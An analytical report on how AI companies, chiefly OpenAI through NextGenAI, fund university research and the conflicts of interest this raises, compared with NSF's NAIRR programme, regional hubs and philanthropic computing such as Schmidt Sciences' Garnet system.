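OpenAI's stake in the results varies among the consortium's projects. Catherine Brownstein of Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital received a NextGenAI grant to help diagnose patients with rare diseases sooner. Her research uses AI to search patients' genomes for the genes responsible. She told Chen and Im that she was working with an OpenAI engineer, and that the early results included potential diagnoses for "a handful of individuals" whom doctors had been unable to diagnose.

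The engineer has a professional interest in the project's success, and Brownstein has a tie to the company whose technology she is using, which is enough for a conflict of interest. OpenAI would also benefit from the publicity if its model helped sick children. But the company would lose little if the project failed, and other specialists can check a proposed diagnosis against the patient's genes and symptoms. The greater risk is in the summary of the results. A report would make the model look better than it is if it listed the successful cases and left out the false leads, or if it included no test of a competitor's model on the same patients.

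There is little sign that OpenAI chose the subject. Brownstein already worked on genes behind rare diseases, and both institutions had worked with OpenAI before. The company may have had more influence over the choice of tool. Applications from Harvard researchers were reviewed case by case, but Chen and Im did not report who reviewed them. The review would be a check on OpenAI only if the reviewers were independent of the company.

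OpenAI's interest is closer to the research question at Duke. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy announced in March 2025 that the university and OpenAI would study how AI can speed up science and produce a roadmap for governments and universities on adopting it. They would also forecast the economic benefits, from faster laboratory work to growth in national income. The announcement named two Duke professors as leaders, David Hoffman and Ronnie Chatterji. Chatterji had become OpenAI's chief economist in October 2024.

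Chatterji has kept both positions. OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), a page for an August 2026 event, lists him as the company's chief economist and a distinguished professor at Duke. According to his Duke faculty page, *Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, Ph.D*, he leads OpenAI's research team on the economic and social effects of AI. He therefore has a conflict of interest, under Bosten and Kleinberg's definition, on the subject of the forecasts. Duke stated his OpenAI post in its announcement, so readers of the forecasts can at least take it into account.

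OpenAI would prefer a high forecast to a low one, because a large predicted benefit could help it win customers and persuade governments to support the industry. Such a forecast is also much harder to check than a diagnosis. It depends on assumptions about how quickly laboratories adopt AI and how many discoveries follow, and it may take a decade to prove wrong. Two honest economists could reach very different figures, so a funder's interest could affect the result without even the economists noticing.

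OpenAI also took part in the early discussion of what Duke's researchers might study. *Duke and OpenAI Launch AI for Metascience Initiative with Campus Events* (Hong and Gross, 2025) describes a lunch on the day the call for proposals opened. Chatterji and two other OpenAI employees led the conversation, and faculty members shared project ideas they were thinking of submitting. One of the employees, Chan Park, the company's head of policy for the United States and Canada, spoke later that day about the importance of access to data and computing power, and said he saw Duke's research as a way to help policymakers understand AI. These events were public and may have been useful to applicants, but they also gave OpenAI a chance to indicate which ideas it liked before anyone had written a proposal.

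Duke did keep some separation between OpenAI and the selection of winners. Deep Tech at Duke, which houses the programme, named a selection team of Hoffman and two colleagues, Buz Waitzkin and Merritt Cahoon. A faculty advisory committee, whose members included the law professors Nita Farahany and Brandon Garrett, reviewed the proposals with them. Chatterji was not listed in either group. Duke also promised to publish all the programme's findings, which should make it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. Deep Tech as a whole also has support from the university's provost and philanthropic foundations, but OpenAI funds this programme.

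The four winning projects do more than promote AI. One team planned a randomised trial of a voice assistant meant to help researchers from different disciplines understand each other, and the trial could show that it doesn't help. Another would teach students to spot flawed reasoning in AI's answers. The other two would use language models to find promising research and to map the obstacles that slow science. But the programme's theme was how AI can accelerate discovery, so even with a fair committee, a proposal to investigate whether AI is filling journals with weak papers would have fitted less well.

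The economic forecast is not one of the four projects. Duke named no separate author or reviewer for it in either announcement, so the committee that chose the grants may have no role in it. An outside economist could provide a similar safeguard by checking the forecast's assumptions and publishing the results under less optimistic ones.

OpenAI's stake would be greatest in a project that tested its own product. For example, a NextGenAI grant might pay a medical school to measure how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. A bad result could lose OpenAI customers and invite regulation, while a good one would be valuable because it came from a university. This case most resembles a drug trial. A promise to publish would not be enough, since OpenAI could still pick a team whose methods tend to find few errors. The medical school would also need to choose the test questions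 without OpenAI's help and keep them secret until the test was over, so that the company could not improve the model's answers to those questions in particular.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The scheme, which is separate from NextGenAI, has protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and the publication of results. A university team testing ChatGPT with OpenAI funding would need rules on the same points, agreed before it saw any results.

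## Public computing programmes as an alternative

Researchers who would rather not depend on an AI company can ask the government for computing power. In the United States, the main programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR reaches many more institutions than NextGenAI does, but it isn't wholly public, because companies including OpenAI supply some of its resources.

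### How NAIRR works

The NAIRR Pilot accepts applications from researchers and educators at US universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies, and from start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants don't have to be US citizens, though a few federal facilities require citizenship.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a presentation for applicants (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), describes how research teams apply for computing resources. A team writes up to three pages on its scientific goal, the computing it needs and its readiness to start. At least two reviewers judge the proposal on criteria that include feasibility, need and fit with the programme's focus areas. A separate committee then matches successful projects to machines or services, sometimes giving them less than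 they asked for. Applicants receive a decision within three months. Successful teams have up to a year to use their allocation and must share their results openly. Newcomers can ask for a smaller "Start-Up" allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to approve.

Much of the computing comes from supercomputers that federal agencies already support. In September 2025 the catalogue included five systems with a total of about 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation GPUs, though NAIRR's users share such machines with other scientists. One sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rated "excellent" was for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of chip. A laboratory with four GPUs, the typical number in the 2024 survey of academics, would need about 17 months to supply the GPU time alone.

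Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all fifty states in its first two and a half years. NSF had counted just over 400 after eighteen months, so more than half joined over the next twelve months.

### From pilot to permanent service

For a time it was unclear how long NAIRR would last. When the pilot had made about 340 awards, UIDP, an association that promotes partnerships between universities and companies, told its readers they had less than eight months left to use it. NSF has since decided to make the service permanent. In September 2026 it announced a $35 million, five-year award to set up a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the center's duties, which include building a single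 website for users, training them, and coordinating the agencies, universities and companies that supply the resources.

The $35 million pays for this coordination. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the award to do research or to buy or run the computers that researchers use. NextGenAI's $50 million includes grants, computing money and credits, while the NSF figure leaves out nearly everything a NAIRR user receives, so comparing the two figures does not show that OpenAI's programme is larger.

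The State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, which NSF announced in August 2026, is a better public comparison for NextGenAI's computing funds. It will put $100 million into regional partnerships that give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing and train people to use it. State and local governments, universities, philanthropies and companies can take part. NSF said in its September announcement that the Operations Center will work with these hubs. Researchers may therefore eventually be able to use regional and national machines through connected services.

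### NAIRR and NextGenAI compared

The clearest difference is eligibility. A computer scientist at a small college in Kansas can apply to NAIRR but not to NextGenAI, because OpenAI chose the fifteen member institutions. Access may also be limited within a member university. Michigan's first call, according to the copy on Granted AI, was open only to tenure-track and research-track faculty at the Ann Arbor campus. However, NextGenAI includes Oxford and Sciences Po, while NAIRR does not serve researchers based outside the United States.

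NAIRR also gives its suppliers less say in choosing projects. At Michigan, OpenAI shared the final decision with the university. Mississippi and Texas A&M choose projects themselves, and the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *GAIRE Program Award Recipients* (2026) announced ten winners, the most its call had allowed. In NAIRR, reviewers judge a proposal's merit before any supplier has a say, but every supplier, including the companies, has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources.

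Applicants who are uneasy about this and want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the non-government partners. That would suit a team training a rival to a company's model, but not a team that wanted to test ChatGPT with OpenAI credits, since OpenAI would have to know about the project to supply the credits.

Researchers can do more with NextGenAI's support than with NAIRR's. NAIRR provides infrastructure and expects applicants to have other money for research, so a professor without a grant could win thousands of GPU-hours but have no one to write the code. At Michigan, by contrast, NextGenAI money can pay students, as Wellman told Drepaul, and the university can buy computing wherever it likes. NAIRR's support is less flexible than cash but often less restrictive than API credits, because researchers can run any open model on a public supercomputer and inspect its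 weights.

Neither programme guarantees an individual researcher long-term support. NAIRR allocations last up to twelve months, as do the projects in Michigan's first round. NSF will review the Operations Center after two years, and continued funding depends on the centre's performance, the government's priorities and the money available. If these conditions are favourable, NSF may renew the award for another five years. OpenAI has published no comparable schedule for NextGenAI as a whole.

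### Company contributions to NAIRR

According to NSF's list of contributions, OpenAI committed up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. It also offered up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and universities and minority-serving institutions, and tools for digitising large datasets. The two sums total at most $1.25 million, one-fortieth of what OpenAI promised NextGenAI.

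This support is tied, and OpenAI also restricted the larger part to research on safety and evaluation. That restriction is unusual because critics expect companies to avoid funding such research. NAIRR's reviewers, not OpenAI, judge the proposals. A small donation on these terms could do more for outside scrutiny than a much larger one for adopting AI in the classroom.

Nvidia and Microsoft promised more. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud, through which researchers can also use OpenAI's models. UIDP, an association, roughly estimated NSF's own investment at $30 million and companies' in-kind contributions at a further $80 million a year. The estimate probably depends on what companies charge for their services, but it suggests that the public programme relies heavily on private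 suppliers.

Those supplies can run out. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop's catalogue listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". According to the earlier call for proposals in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, resources might leave the pilot once projects had taken up the available contributions, which may be what happened. Researchers training their own models could still use the federal supercomputers, but these can't replace a particular company's closed model for researchers who need one.

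Public review can make the choice of projects more independent, but it can't remove a project's reliance on a private product. In another sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rated "excellent", the applicants ran a public data website with about a million users a month and wanted $16,000 of OpenAI credits a year to answer users' queries. If OpenAI changed or withdrew the model, the website would face the same problem whether the credits had come through NAIRR or NextGenAI.

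### Government priorities and unequal use

Governments have their own views about what researchers should study. At the launch, NSF said the pilot would begin with safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and with uses of AI in healthcare and environmental and infrastructure sustainability. The call for proposals that Argonne posted in 2024 included AI safety, cancer treatment and climate among its focus areas. The list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 gave priority to interpretability, security and trust, the automation of science, open-source models and a workforce trained in AI, and did not name AI safety, cancer treatment or climate.

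The NAIRR Pilot's managers originally had the job of carrying out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, according to the pilot's management page. NSF now presents NAIRR as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The change may matter less in practice than on paper. Interpretability research overlaps with safety research, the 2025 presentation still gave medical imaging as an example project, and NAIRR can consider subjects outside its focus areas. But reviewers do consider how well a proposal fits those areas, among other criteria, so a climate proposal probably starts at a disadvantage. The list of focus areas therefore shapes the research agenda, just as it would if a company had drawn it up. Anthropic's contribution to NAIRR, however, supported climate research, giving ten researchers on climate-related projects access to its model Claude.

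Government support removes one conflict of interest. NSF does not sell a chatbot, so it would not lose customers if a study found that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. It is less clearly a neutral funder of research that might embarrass the government, such as a study of how federal agencies use AI.

Allen and Taufer worry about a slower effect. If working on a few national priorities is the surest way to get funding, universities may hire staff and design courses to match, and fewer places may support unconventional work. They raise this as a question for their colleagues to investigate and do not measure how much of it has happened.

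Public computing has not reached everyone equally either. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the US classification, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, but its application process could reproduce the pattern. Reviewers look for experience of similar work, and applicants need their own money for staff, both of which are easier to find at a large research university. The Start-Up allocations should help with experience, since a team can use one to run tests and then cite them in a full application, but they don't cover salaries.

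### When grants are harder to win

The need for outside salaries is a bigger drawback now that federal grants are becoming scarcer. In fiscal year 2025, the share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19%, and the number of new grants fell by about 20%, according to Allen and Taufer. These figures imply that researchers submitted roughly 9% more proposals. NSF's total funding held steady, so the money went to fewer, larger projects.

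The effect shows in research spending at university computing departments that award doctorates. In the latest year of a survey that Allen and Taufer cite, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed.

This shortage strengthens the case for accepting company money. A researcher whose NSF proposal has failed may have no realistic way to do the study without an OpenAI grant, and a study with a declared funder is usually worth more to the public than no study. NextGenAI can't do much about the national shortage, though, because its money goes only to its members. The shortage also weakens a university's bargaining position, since a laboratory with no other offers may agree to a clause that gives the company a say over publication.

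The government's expert advisers do not expect public money to replace private partners. A 2026 study that NSF commissioned from the National Academies found that demand for research computing and the price of hardware were rising faster than public investment. The National Academies' summary of the study, *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, calls on NSF to partner with other agencies and with vendors.

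### Open research and who would pay for it

Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) leaders John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning base their case for universities more on openness than on freedom from bias. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), they argue that modern AI grew out of shared methods, datasets and software, much of it from universities. Companies built on this work and for years published their own. They write that companies are now withdrawing from open research: Meta has made deep cuts to its research unit, Google DeepMind delays papers by six months, and OpenAI prefers blog posts to peer-reviewed articles. In their view, it falls to universities to keep AI research open because universities don't answer to shareholders.

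The history is persuasive, and it gives universities a reason to want more than access to finished models. A grant that lets a laboratory use ChatGPT does little to restore the flow of published methods that the four describe. Their argument is weakest on how to restore it. They concede that universities lack the computing power, the data and the mix of researchers and engineers that large models require. They propose a network of university research centres in several countries that would share all of these, with governments, non-profits and "industry partners" among the collaborators. They don't say what it would cost or how much companies should pay. They also have a stake in the proposal, because they head an institute that would be an obvious candidate to host such a centre.

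The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is already leading a similar project in the United States. It is building a family of fully open models for scientists, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Researchers will be able to study and modify these models in ways that OpenAI's leading products don't allow. But a company is still paying slightly more than half. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when open models spread, which happens to be what academics want too.

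Philanthropies can fund large computers without a company as the donor. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois announced in November that it would acquire and run a system called Garnet with a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences (NCSA, 2026). The grant is more than six times the size of the NextGenAI fund and supports a single site. Garnet will be part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which also includes Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago, and should open in mid-2027. It will serve researchers around the world in many fields, with some of its time reserved for Illinois.

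Under the network's rules, the research institutions own and operate the machines. A donor who loses interest can decline to pay for the next computer but can't switch off the present one, whereas API credits depend on the issuing company honouring them. The arrangement still has ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt, who funds the organisation with his wife Wendy, used to run Google, and Garnet will use Nvidia's chips. Philanthropists can also have favourite subjects, so much will depend on who decides which projects get time on the machine.
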